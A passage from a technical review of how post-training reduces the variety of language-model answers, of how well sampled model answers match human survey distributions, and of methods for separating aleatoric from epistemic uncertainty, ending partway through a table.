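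Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that training on more imitation data can also increase variety. They measured the probability that two answers to the same prompt match, which is Σ p(a)². A 70–30 split gives 0.58 and an even split gives 0.50. Before further training, survey answers from three of the four assistants tested matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's answers did. After enough training on people's answers, all four were close to the human level. On programming problems, they measured how similar the programs were instead of counting exact matches. Some models started out more varied than people and others less, and training moved the typical result towards the human level in both cases.

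The two sets of results are compatible because imitation moved a model towards the variety of its training data in both cases. As in the tests on translation and stories, though, two sets of answers can be equally varied without containing the same answers.

### Where the explanations conflict

Researchers disagree about which stage of training reduces variety most. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) attributes the loss to DPO, because imitation left the variety of a Mistral-based model's answers nearly unchanged and DPO then reduced it. In the Olmo 3 Think models, imitation removed 62% of the variety and DPO only 4%. In OLMo-2, the ability to randomise got worse at every stage. Imitation left less variety for DPO to remove in the Think models, which could explain part of the difference from Liu's results.

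Reward cannot be the whole explanation, because Mistral's assistant got much worse at randomising although its public description mentions only imitation. Training on rewards also does not always narrow a model's answers. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of their variety, even without a penalty for moving away from the base model. Giving all correct answers equal rewards may have helped, as the formula predicts. But reinforcement learning removed a large share of the Instruct model's variety on school mathematics problems. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) argues that errors build up over long runs and degrade the distribution, whichever algorithm a developer uses.

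The evidence also conflicts on whether a narrowed model keeps its knowledge of the alternatives. Jang and colleagues conclude that it does, because assistants can describe distributions they cannot sample from. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models to favour one side of cultural questions, such as individual choice over group loyalty. The models came to favour that side by default and then became harder to steer towards the other, whether they were trained with imitation, preference-based reinforcement learning or DPO. When steering failed, the models usually also could not identify which of two answers expressed the other side.

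This conflict comes partly from differences between the tests. Jang and colleagues' prompts stated the distribution, while Dierking and colleagues' models had to work out which answer fitted a described value. Training the models only to recognise the matching answers restored much of their ability to follow instructions and mostly preserved their default preference. This is easier to explain if the narrowed models still had some of the relevant knowledge but had stopped using it.

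### Does lost variety matter for questions of fact?

The random-number result shows that an answer's share of samples does not always measure how probable the model's information makes it. Nothing GPT-4o could have learned makes 42 a 78% likely result of a fair draw from a hundred numbers. This raises the possibility that an assistant's agreement with itself about a date or a name might be equally meaningless.

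A tendency to repeat the most probable answer ruins a model's attempts to pick random numbers but can help it recall a date, because random numbers should be evenly spread and a question about a date has one correct answer. Jang and colleagues exclude factual recall from their conclusions.

Stories are also a poor guide to factual questions, because thousands of stories can be equally good. On a factual question, raters who know the answer will prefer the right one, and their taste for typical text matters less. If they cannot tell which answer is right, the formula predicts that training will push the model further towards the base model's most common answer, true or false, so the effect should be worst for obscure facts. Zhang and colleagues' ratings do not test that prediction, because they compared responses that raters considered equally correct.

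Liu tested factual questions using TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and measured the share of questions on which all ten samples fell into one group. That share rose from 1.0% in the Qwen3-14B base model to 28.5% in the assistant. But it was only 1.0% for a Mistral 7B assistant and 0.5% for Tulu-3, which was trained with imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning.

Mistral's result is the strongest evidence against inferring that a model that misses requested distributions will also repeat the same answer to factual questions. Its assistant missed all five of Jang and colleagues' requested distributions by a wide margin, yet in Liu's study its answers to factual questions almost always varied. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, however. Liu also grouped answers by shared word pairs, which can separate answers that mean the same thing.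 Grouping by numerical representations of meaning instead raised the share of questions on which the answers of Liu's main assistant didn't vary from 40% to 79%. Some of the variation in Mistral's answers may therefore have been in wording.

Results from OpenAI's models also suggest that variation in factual answers can remain useful in a model family that is very bad at producing random numbers. GPT-4o failed nearly every request to randomise, but in Kang and colleagues' tests, the semantic entropy of answers from the smaller GPT-4o-mini predicted errors on trivia questions fairly well.

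Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 models with little variety on one task tended to have little on the others. The Think models lost 63% of their variety on stories and 79% on TruthfulQA. So for models that share a base and much of their training, less varied stories are a reason to suspect less varied factual answers, though they do not establish whether the remaining answers are right.

Semantic entropy cannot rank factual questions on which all ten samples agree. Liu found that the entropy of the token probabilities within a single response still ranked them a little better than chance (AUROC 0.603). Karouzos and colleagues found that, for every model they tested on TruthfulQA, the most common of 16 answers was right less often than a single greedy answer. Samples can therefore agree on a misconception even without post-training.

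## Do sampled answers match human survey responses?

The loss of variety in assistants is a particular problem for researchers who use a model's samples in place of people's answers. In the standard method, a researcher prompts the model with a short description of a survey respondent and a question, and takes one answer. The researcher repeats this for many respondents, adds up the answers and compares the totals with a real survey. According to *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Argyle and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023 and called it "silicon sampling".

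### Variation between people and within them

People's answers to a survey differ partly because people hold different views, and partly because the same person may answer differently on another day. If answers are coded as numbers, their variance splits exactly:

total variance = variance of people's average answers + average variance within one person's answers

The first term's share of the total is called reliability. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) measures it for simulated respondents by asking the model the same question three times with each description. Reliability is 1 if each description gets the same answer on every run, and 0 if answers differ no more between descriptions than between runs of the same description.

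People with fixed but opposite views can produce the same survey totals as people who are each undecided, so a researcher has to question the same people twice to measure how reliable their answers are.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports a test in which 2,058 people answered 49 survey items on two occasions. The correlation between a person's two answers was 0.61, so about 61% of the variance came from stable differences between people and 39% from changes in each person's answers. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, this correlation would mean that a person's two answers agree about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for two people picked at random.

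Other estimates are higher. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses a figure of 0.78, pooled from published studies. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) also points out that some people change their minds between surveys, so the retest correlation understates how reliable answers are. Most of the spread in a survey therefore seems to come from differences between people.

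### When is a repeated answer an error?

Jang and colleagues tested how often GPT-4o repeats its answer when it plays the same survey respondent. They took questions from OpinionQA, which draws on Pew Research Center opinion surveys, and described each respondent by race, sex, age, education, income and party. They ran each of 100 respondent–question pairs 50 times at temperature 1. The model gave the same answer every time for 57 pairs, and gave one answer in more than 90% of runs for 80 pairs.

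A real person would also repeat many answers, so this consistency can be correct. But the model has no memory of earlier runs, and the prompt is the same whether the researcher means to question one person again or someone else with the same six attributes. If 60% of the people who fit a description would answer yes, about 60% of the runs should produce a yes. The model should give the same answer every time only if nearly everyone who fits the description would give that answer, or if the description has enough detail about one person to determine the answer.

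A person's demographic description rarely determines how they will answer a survey question. Ku and colleagues used a 2024 election survey from Taiwan, where always guessing the most common answer was right 46.6% of the time. A statistical model given five demographic facts about each person was right 47.0% of the time. When also given the person's answers to 28 other questions, a model was right 58.3% of the time.

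Demographics explain far more of the variation in language models' answers than in people's. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with respondents to the US General Social Survey. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for a model.

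A model that always gives the most common answer for each description would exaggerate in this way. The effect on the survey totals varies by question. In the example below, there are as many Democrats as Republicans, and the figures are the percentages who say yes.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, people | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Question 1, model | 100 | 0 | 50 |
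| Question 2, people | 60 | 55 | 57.5 |
| Question 2, model | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On question 1, the model's total matches the survey exactly, but party explains all the variation in the model's answers and only 4% of the variation in people's. On question 2, the model's total is off by 42.5 percentage points. A good match on the totals is therefore weak evidence that the model's answers are right for each group. Chen and colleagues found that the models exaggerated gaps between groups by a factor of two to four. A company that used the models to find the group most in favour of something would have picked the wrong group at least half the time.

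More detailed descriptions of respondents should leave less room for disagreement, but only if the model uses the details well. *Item-Mean Surrogates* estimates that simulated respondents recovered 11.5% of the stable differences in how people answer overall and 9.0% of the stable differences specific to each question. The second estimate is less certain because it uses a retest correlation from a different set of questions.

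### Sampled and stated distributions

Jang and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's answer totals with Pew's survey results on 100 OpinionQA questions, each with five answer options. For each question, they described 100 respondents to the model and took one answer for each respondent. The average total variation distance from Pew's results was 0.46, so nearly half the model's answers would have to change to match. Sampling error explains little of this, since 100 answers drawn from Pew's own distribution would differ from it by no more than about 0.08 on average.

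They then left out the respondents and asked the model to write down, in a single response, what percentage of people would choose each option. The distance between this stated distribution and Pew's results was 0.22.

To check whether the simulated respondents were the wrong mix of people, Jang and colleagues drew new descriptions from the people who had answered each question. The distance was 0.48, slightly worse if anything. Sampling also did no better than stated distributions on questions where the model seemed to have little information about public opinion. On the 25 questions with the worst stated distributions, the distance was 0.34 for stated distributions and 0.49 for samples.

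So the spread of GPT-4o's samples is a poor guide even to the model's own information about how people differ.

Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) found a similar difference in a larger study of policy questions, *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. They used 84 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, which surveyed about 60,000 American adults. They divided people into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender, and asked GPT-4o-mini to answer each question 20 times as a member of each group. In separate requests, they asked the model for each group's whole distribution of answers.

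The standard deviation of the simulated individuals' answers was on average 0.423 lower than that of real people's answers, largely because in many sets all 20 answers were the same. The standard deviation of the stated distributions was on average only 0.042 too high, and they were closer to the real distribution than the simulated answers were in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of group and question. Sampling could do better when nearly everyone in a group agreed, because repeating the majority's answer is then almost right.

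Gong and colleagues had the model justify each sampled answer before giving it, which may have narrowed the answers further. But justifications narrowed the stated distributions only slightly, and Jang and colleagues found the same lack of variation in short answers without justifications.

The stated distributions may also match the survey partly because GPT-4o-mini's training data included the survey's results. The Cooperative Election Study released its data in March 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023. Gong and colleagues think it unlikely that the training text included the results for each group, but they cannot rule it out.

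Newer models show the same advantage for stated distributions. Chen and colleagues measured the mismatch with human responses using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated a distribution for each respondent instead of a single answer, the divergence fell from 0.082 to 0.017 on the General Social Survey and from 0.274 to 0.037 on questions from the World Values Survey. The model still exaggerated differences between groups. On the General Social Survey, demographics explained more of the variation in its responses than in human responses, by a median of 8 percentage points with single answers and 10 with stated distributions.

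*BehaviorBench* (2026), which tested models including Claude Opus 5, also found that most general-purpose models matched people's answers more closely when they stated a distribution than when researchers built one from sampled answers. Models trained on data about human behaviour tended to match more closely when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second of all the models on sampled distributions and last on stated ones. The advantage of stated distributions therefore seems to depend on a model's training.

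### Changing the prompt between respondents

A researcher who needs individual simulated respondents, for example to ask them follow-up questions, can't use a stated distribution. For such cases, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the description from one respondent to the next, but kept the description's content the same. The table gives the average distance from Pew's results for GPT-4o and three smaller assistants.

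| Model | Same prompt format | Varied prompt format | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Changing spacing and punctuation had almost no effect, and raising GPT-4o's temperature to 1.5 lowered the distance by only about 0.02. In a test on 13 of the questions, reordering the options alone produced 60% of the improvement. A described respondent's answer can change with the order of the options, so getting the same answer in 50 identical runs is poor evidence that the model has given that respondent a stable opinion.

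As Jang and colleagues acknowledge, almost any extra spread would bring such narrow distributions closer to people's. But random noise would blur the differences between groups, and their method made those differences more realistic. The correlation between the simulated and real gaps between Democrats and Republicans rose from 0.57 to 0.68. The method can add too much variation, however. On eight questions with only two options, it increased the distance between Qwen2.5's distributions and people's from 0.15 to 0.22.

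### SimBench and questions that divide people

The widest comparison of models covers many kinds of human response besides opinion polls. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 data sets, including moral dilemmas, economic choices, personality tests and surveys from around the world. They tested 45 models on how well they predicted the share of people who chose each option. In its simplest form, the score is

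score = 100 × [1 − TV(people, model) / TV(people, even split)]

where TV is total variation distance. Suppose people split 70–30, which is a distance of 0.2 from an even split. A model that predicts 60–40 is off by 0.1 and scores 50. A model that puts everything on the majority's answer is off by 0.3 and scores −50, worse than predicting an even split. The published scores divide by the average distance over a whole data set, so that the formula still works for questions on which people split evenly.

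The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Larger models generally did better, but more reasoning made little difference. Models did best on ordinary opinion questions and worst on subjects such as manipulativeness, conspiracy beliefs and taste in jokes. They also did worse when asked about a particular group instead of a whole population, especially groups defined by religious practice. Hu and colleagues chose the group questions for their large differences between groups, so the drop may be smaller on typical questions.

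They also compared 13 base models with the assistants built from them. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank as people became more divided and disappeared when the entropy of their answers reached about 0.8 of its maximum, which for two options is a split of about 76–24. Above that level, post-training lowered scores.

Hu and colleagues scored base models on their token probabilities, which repeated sampling at temperature 1 would estimate, but scored assistants on the distributions they stated, because those were more accurate for assistants. The two groups therefore differ both in training and in how their distributions were obtained, and the comparison does not measure how well an assistant's samples match people's answers. Given the studies of stated and sampled distributions, most assistants would probably have scored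 lower if Hu and colleagues had sampled them.

The benchmark's leading models date from early 2025, but later studies using other tests have not found that greater capability solves the problem. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) simulated 4,277 participants in 15 social science studies. Three frontier models matched people's answer distributions less well than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller model. In one study, each of the three gave identical answers within each experimental condition.

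Too little variation also distorts the results of simulated experiments. Researchers often report Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. A difference of 0.5 points gives a d of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 1, but a d of 2 if the standard deviation shrinks to 0.25. The average error in d was 0.80 for the Qwen model and between 1.25 and 3.90 for the frontier models. Chiron, a model trained to predict human behaviour, kept a realistic spread and had a smaller error in its answer distributions than any of the other four models.

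Training on survey answers can bring the variation in a model's answers close to that in people's without making the distributions match. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered study, compared simulated and real answers to 22 questions. The average variance was 0.10 for people, 0.06 for a model without extra training and 0.09 for two models trained on earlier survey data. The trained models' distributions still differed significantly from people's on at least 21 of the 22 questions.

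### Other predictors lose variation too

Ku and colleagues question whether language models are unusual in giving answers that vary less than people's. For each Taiwanese survey respondent, they gave three models the person's demographics, the person's answers to 28 questions, and the share of the population choosing each answer. They then asked the models for the person's answers to 14 other questions. The standard deviation of the models' answers averaged between 0.67 and 0.85 times that of people's answers. The ratio was 0.72 for a random forest, an ordinary statistical predictor, trained on the same survey.

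A predictor that always gives each person's most likely answer loses variation even when its probabilities are exact, just as always guessing heads for a coin that favours heads leaves out the tails. The random forest works this way because it is designed to predict individuals correctly as often as possible. Sampling is supposed to avoid the problem by returning each answer as often as people give it. The comparison with the random forest helps to explain the lost variation, but anyone who wants a realistic population still has to correct for it.

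On some questions the models' answers varied more than people's. When Ku and colleagues asked where respondents stood between independence for Taiwan and unification with China, on a scale from 0 to 10, the ratio of the models' spread to people's reached 1.24. But the models gave the right number only 23% of the time, compared with 56% for the random forest.

*LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) cites two 2024 studies that found opposite errors. Bisbee and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers varied less than people's. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 43 models on the American Community Survey and found that the models' answers had higher entropy than people's. They also found that the order of the options affected the answers. A model with no basis for choosing among the options might spread its answers evenly over them, so high entropy is not evidence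 that it has learned how people disagree.

A model can also match the average human response without matching how people's responses vary. If half of shoppers buy no noodles and half buy ten packs, a model that always answers "five" has the right average but matches no individual shopper. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on an unpublished 2010 experiment in which 52 young Koreans said which instant noodles they would buy under 12 promotions. The data were not public, so the models are unlikely to have learned the results in training.

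Moon and colleagues measured how far, on average, the simulated numbers of packs would have to move to match people's answers. Qwen3-VL-8B came closest to people's average purchases, with a typical error of 0.73 packs, but its distributions were off by 1.81 packs. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best distributions, which were off by 1.47. Using people's pooled answers as the prediction for every promotion gave an error of only 0.64. This baseline is hard to beat because the promotions changed people's purchases only modestly. Asking the models to reason before answering made their distributions worse.

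The models did much better at predicting which brand people would choose, and several beat the pooled answers. But each prompt stated the respondent's own brand preferences as percentages, such as 50% for one brand, 30% for another and 20% for the third, so some of the realistic spread in brand choices may have come from the prompts.

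## Can additional information separate the two uncertainties?

Comparing a model's samples with a survey requires many human answers to every question. Two answers per question can be enough to separate the world's uncertainty from the model's, if the answers are independent and a training set contains enough such pairs. Without such pairs, researchers have tried to get the missing information from other models or by changing the prompt.

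### Two answers to the same question

Rubin's figure is a drawing that people can see as either a vase or two faces. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee et al., 2026) uses it to compare two sets of drawings. In the first, every drawing is ambiguous, and each viewer is equally likely to say "vase" or "faces". In the second, half the drawings clearly show a vase and half clearly show faces, but the model has not learned to tell them apart. A calibrated model gives "vase" a probability of 0.5 for every drawing in both sets. One label per drawing would not distinguish the sets, because half the labels are "vase" either way.

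Now suppose two people label each drawing independently. In the first set, both say "vase" 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. In the second, they always agree, so both say "vase" 50% of the time. The model's epistemic uncertainty is

epistemic variance = P(both yes) − P(yes)²

which is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the ambiguous drawings and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the clear ones.

To see why this works, let p\* be the share of people who would say yes to a particular drawing. Two independent viewers both say yes with probability p\*². Over all the drawings that the model treats alike, P(yes) is the average of p\* and P(both yes) is the average of p\*². Subtracting P(yes)² from P(both yes) gives the variance of p\*. This variance is zero only when every drawing in the group has the same p\*, in which case the model's probability is right for each of them.

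The total variance of a yes-or-no answer is P(yes) − P(yes)². Subtracting the epistemic part leaves P(yes) − P(both yes), which is the aleatoric part. The last row of the table adds a mixed case.

| Drawings | P(yes) | P(both yes) | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance | P(second yes) after a first yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All split people 50–50 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Half clearly yes, half clearly no | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
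| Half split 80–20, half 20–80 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.68 |

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) turn this into a training method in *Experts Don't Cheat*. They train a model to predict two independent answers to each question, and give it the first answer when it predicts the second. As the last column shows, the first answer helps it predict the second only if the model was missing something. Someone who knows that viewers split evenly over a drawing learns nothing about the second viewer's answer from the first viewer's.

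After training, no more human answers are necessary. The model computes the probability of its own answer twice, first from the question alone and then with that answer given as the first of the pair. Multiplying the two probabilities gives P(both yes). This is consistent with the proof that no score computed from p alone can separate the two uncertainties, because the model learned the second probability from the paired data.

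### What the method guarantees

If a model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, Johnson and colleagues prove that the epistemic variance equals the average squared gap between the model's probability and the true one. A small variance therefore limits how many large gaps there can be. For any β between 0 and 1,

Pr(gap ≥ √(variance/β)) ≤ β

Suppose a model gives many coins a 50% chance of heads, with an epistemic variance of 0.0005. Setting β to 0.05 gives √(0.0005/0.05) = 0.1, so at least 95% of those coins have a true probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. With the maximum variance of 0.25, the same formula gives 2.2, which is too large to exclude any probability.

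For long answers, Johnson and colleagues instead divide the probability the model initially gives a response by the probability it gives the same response after being shown it as the first answer. Suppose people report digits of π in two equally common ways, such as "That's six" and "It's the number 6". A model that has learned the digit gives "That's six" a probability of 0.5 both times, so the ratio is 1. A model with no information about the digit initially gives each of the twenty possible responses a probability of 0.05. Seeing "That's six" as the first answer reveals the digit but not how the second answer will be worded, so the probability of "That's six" rises to 0.5 and the ratio is 0.1.

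They prove that the share of responses the true source would never give is at most 1 minus the average ratio. In the example, this limit is 0 for the first model and 90% for the second, the rate at which a random guess at a digit is wrong. Variation in wording does not count against either model.

Both results assume calibrated predictions of pairs, which training may not produce in practice. For yes-or-no answers, Johnson and colleagues also give a procedure that uses a separate set of pairs to widen the limits. It works with high probability even if the original predictions were badly calibrated.

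Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, extend the method from two answers to any number k. Pairs reveal only the average and variance of p\*, and different groups can share both. In one group, doctors might split 25–75 on half the X-rays and 75–25 on the other half. In another, they might split evenly on three quarters of the X-rays and all agree on the rest, answering yes for half of those and no for the other half. Both groups have an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.0625. But the average entropy of the doctors' answers is 0.56 nats in the first group and 0.52 in the second, so pairs are not enough to measure that entropy exactly.

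A model is higher-order calibrated if it predicts the whole mixture of values of p\* in each group of inputs that it treats alike. Ahdritz and colleagues prove, without assumptions about how the world produces the answers, that such a model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty equals the true average over the group. The guarantee does not apply to individual inputs, so a truly ambiguous scan can get a low aleatoric estimate if the model confuses it with many clear ones.

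### Tests on images and synthetic text

Both teams tested their methods on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each of which at least 50 people sorted into one of ten classes. For several methods, Johnson and colleagues compared the predicted epistemic variance with the actual squared gap between the model's probabilities and people's labels. They also made a harder version by adding classes and scrambling the central pixels of each image. The figures are sums over all classes.

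| Method | Original: predicted, actual | Harder: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, with the better of two network designs | 0.054, 0.052 | 0.153, 0.150 |
| Pairs, with an ordinary network | 0.052, 0.068 | 0.134, 0.154 |
| Disagreement among eight networks | 0.014, 0.053 | 0.014, 0.148 |
| Treating all spread as missing knowledge | 0.142, 0.065 | 0.682, 0.161 |

On the harder images, the eight networks made much larger errors but disagreed no more than before. Treating all the spread as missing knowledge overestimated the gap in the model's knowledge more than fourfold, because it counted people's real disagreements as part of that gap.

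Ahdritz and colleagues found that estimates of aleatoric uncertainty improved with more labels per image, and that using more than two gave a clear gain. The images with the most epistemic uncertainty relative to aleatoric were mainly easy for people but showed objects from unusual angles or in close-up. The images with the most aleatoric uncertainty were mostly of poor quality. A few, including one of a cat in someone's arms, looked clear but had divided the people who labelled them.

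There is less evidence from text. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model, with 19 million parameters, on true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". Early digits came up more often in training, so the model learned those and not the later ones. For each of the first 3,000 digits, the researchers sampled 120 statements from the model. The share of false statements was usually slightly below the theorem's limit. The model had not learned digit 2,506, for example, and its statement "Sure, that's six" had a ratio of 0.25. But some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed statements had ratios of 10,000 or more.

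In another test, a model learned to cross a simulated frozen lake by imitating experts who always knew where the ice was unsafe. The model could see the unsafe patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, paths across the lake got low ratios, so a rule that rejected low-ratio paths kept the model on the shore. The experts' paths had varied with the location of the patch, which the model could not see. The paired demonstrations revealed this because both experts in a pair had avoided the same patch.

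### How many pairs are enough?

Ciosek and colleagues studied how much data it takes to check a model's stated epistemic variance against the truth. For yes-or-no answers, the error of their estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs, so halving the error takes about four times as many pairs. They also prove that no method can beat this in the same setting by more than a factor that grows slowly with n.

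Their result applies to models whose outputs have a little added random noise. Without the noise or some other restriction, the worst-case error might never shrink, however many pairs a researcher collected. A model can give almost every input a slightly different probability, which leaves no groups to average over.

In a simulation, Ciosek and colleagues deliberately undertrained 20 networks so that their disagreement had a correlation of only 0.10 with the true epistemic variance. Correcting the disagreement with 20,000 pairs raised the correlation to 0.74. They then used real judgements of weather-related sentiment, with 20 votes on each of 300 items, to test whether corrected scores could find the items on which two new workers would disagree. The corrected scores found 46.4 disagreements per 100 items checked, compared with 30.9 for a correction based on single labels and 49.8 for the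 best possible choice of items. The scores in this second test were constructed so that neither the mean nor the variance was informative alone, so the gain would probably be smaller for an ordinary model.

More possible answers make the task much harder. The amount of data required by Ahdritz and colleagues' theorem grows with the number of different combinations of k labels. With two possible labels there are 3 combinations of two and 6 of five, but with ten possible labels there are 55 and 2,002. Under the theorem, about 1,000 pairs per group are enough to learn the mixture within an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence when there are two possible labels. With ten possible labels and sets of five, the figure is about 278,000 sets per group, though fewer may be enough in either case. Open-ended questions can have far more than ten possible answers.

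### A larger model as a stand-in for the truth

Ordinary text seldom includes two continuations of the same long passage, so Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, used a larger model as an approximate reference for how much the continuations vary. A small model may be unsure what follows "Vänern is the largest lake in" because it has not learned the fact, and unsure what follows "Vänern is" because many continuations are reasonable. A larger model should be nearly certain in the first case and still unsure in the second.

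One study ran pairs of models, such as LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 65B, on Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended. Where the small model was unsure of the next token, the study labelled its uncertainty epistemic if the larger model's entropy was below about 0.2, and aleatoric if the larger model was about as unsure. The researchers then trained a linear probe on the small model's activations to predict the label without the larger model. The probe's AUROC was above 0.9 on Wikipedia, and probes trained there scored above 0.8 on other kinds of text, such as computer code.

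The researchers trained separate versions of the probe on tokens with similar small-model entropies, to stop it from relying on that entropy. They also left out tokens on which the larger model's entropy was intermediate, which made the task easier than it would be in use. Tomov and colleagues' probes did much worse on questions with several right answers, but those probes had to predict the distance from a reference distribution, not whether another model would be certain.

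The method's main weakness is that the larger model also has gaps in its knowledge. If neither model has learned what the protein STARD10 does, both will be uncertain, and the method will label their lack of knowledge as aleatoric uncertainty. A post-trained larger model could cause the opposite mistake. GPT-4o usually returns 42 when asked for a random number from 1 to 100, so a small model that correctly spread its answers over all hundred numbers would seem to lack knowledge.

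### Changing the prompt

Putting an earlier answer in the prompt also lets a model see it without special training. Ahdritz and colleagues tried this with single tokens. They gave a small model the original text, a possible next token and the original text again, and checked whether its next prediction became more certain. They expected the model to copy the token if it lacked a fact, and to copy it less if it had learned that many continuations were possible. The test predicted a larger model's certainty better than chance.

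Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed a similar method for whole answers in 2024. As Hamidieh and colleagues describe it, the method questions one model repeatedly, adds its earlier answers to later prompts, and measures inconsistencies in the probabilities. Suppose a model names heat and fuel equally often as a component of the fire triangle. If it has learned that both are right, adding "heat" to the prompt should leave the split at 50–50. If it instead repeats the answer in the prompt 90% of the time, the first answer carries information about the second. This information is ln 2 minus the entropy of a 90–10 split, or 0.693 − 0.325 ≈ 0.37 nats.

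This uses the same reasoning as paired training, but without the training that makes a model's response to an earlier answer meaningful. A model might repeat a word because it tends to copy its prompt, and a model that assigns high probability to a wrong answer might keep giving it. In Guo and colleagues' study, models sometimes switched to a user's wrong answer even when their samples had all agreed.

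The evidence also conflicts on where the method helps. Hamidieh and colleagues report that it helped mainly on questions with several right answers and little on single-answer questions. Tomov and colleagues found it little better than semantic entropy on questions with several right answers.

Another approach is to make the question clearer. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, describe a 2024 method by Hou and colleagues in which a language model writes several clarified versions of a question and the model under test answers each one. If C stands for the clarification and Y for the answer, the total entropy splits into two parts:

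H(Y) = average entropy of Y within each clarification + information that C gives about Y

The question "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" could refer to a team or a player. Suppose the model always names the New York Yankees when asked about teams, but splits evenly between Yogi Berra and Joe DiMaggio when asked about players. If the two readings are equally likely, the three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and their total entropy is 1.04 nats. The average entropy within the two readings is (0 + 0.69)/2 = 0.35 nats, which the method classifies as epistemic. The remaining 0.69 nats come from the choice of reading, and the method classifies them as aleatoric.

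These labels work only if each clarified question has one right answer. "Name one component of the fire triangle" is already clear, but it has three right answers. A model that gives each equally often has 1.10 nats of entropy that no clarification removes, and the method counts all of it as missing knowledge. The result also depends on the model that writes the clarifications, which may miss the meaning the user intended. Walha and colleagues say Hou and colleagues found that a small model trained to write clarifications could support uncertainty estimates comparable to those from larger commercial models. Walha and colleagues keep the same two parts but measure how similar the answers are instead of sorting them into strict groups. They report better detection of ambiguity and errors than earlier methods, but measuring similarity more precisely does not solve the problem of several right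 answers.

### Disagreement between different models

Asking other models can reveal errors that one model repeats in every sample. Hamidieh and colleagues compare a model's answers with each other and with answers from models of similar size that other companies trained:

total = 1 − average similarity to the other models' answers

epistemic = total − (1 − average similarity among the model's own answers)

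If a model always gives the same wrong answer and the other models never give it, the variation within the model is 0 and the epistemic score is 1. The score falls to 0.5 if half of the other models' answers repeat the error, and to 0 if all of them do.

The researchers tested five post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. They compared two samples from each model with ten samples from a single model, so both methods used ten responses. On every task, the total score had a higher average AUROC than variation within one model, with the largest gains on HotpotQA (0.15), CoQA (0.14) and German–English translation (0.13). On SimpleQA, using the total score raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 5% of answers with the least variation within a model, wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic scores than right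 ones.

The total score is therefore a useful warning of error, but its two parts do not reliably match the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a model asked what *kichwa* means answers "head" half the time and "tail" the other half, while all the other models correctly answer "head". If similarity is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise, the total score and the variation within the model are both 0.5. That leaves an epistemic score of 0, although the model lacks a fact that all the others have.

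Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that the score also rises when answers differ but are all correct. The score worked best where models tended to get the same questions right, and worst on summarising news articles, where many summaries are acceptable.

### Can uncertainty be split into three parts?

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, propose replacing the two kinds of uncertainty with three sources, each of which calls for a different remedy. An ambiguous prompt calls for a clarifying question, missing knowledge for a search, and randomness in decoding for different settings. To measure each source, they vary one thing, hold the rest fixed and compute the semantic entropy of five answers:

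- For ambiguity, they use five rewordings of the question with the same meaning.
- For knowledge, they use five copies of the model, each with a small set of extra weights trained from a different random seed.
- For decoding, they sample the original model five times, at temperature 0.7 in the main results.

The table gives the AUROC of each score for predicting errors on trivia and school mathematics.

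| Data and model | Ambiguity | Knowledge | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
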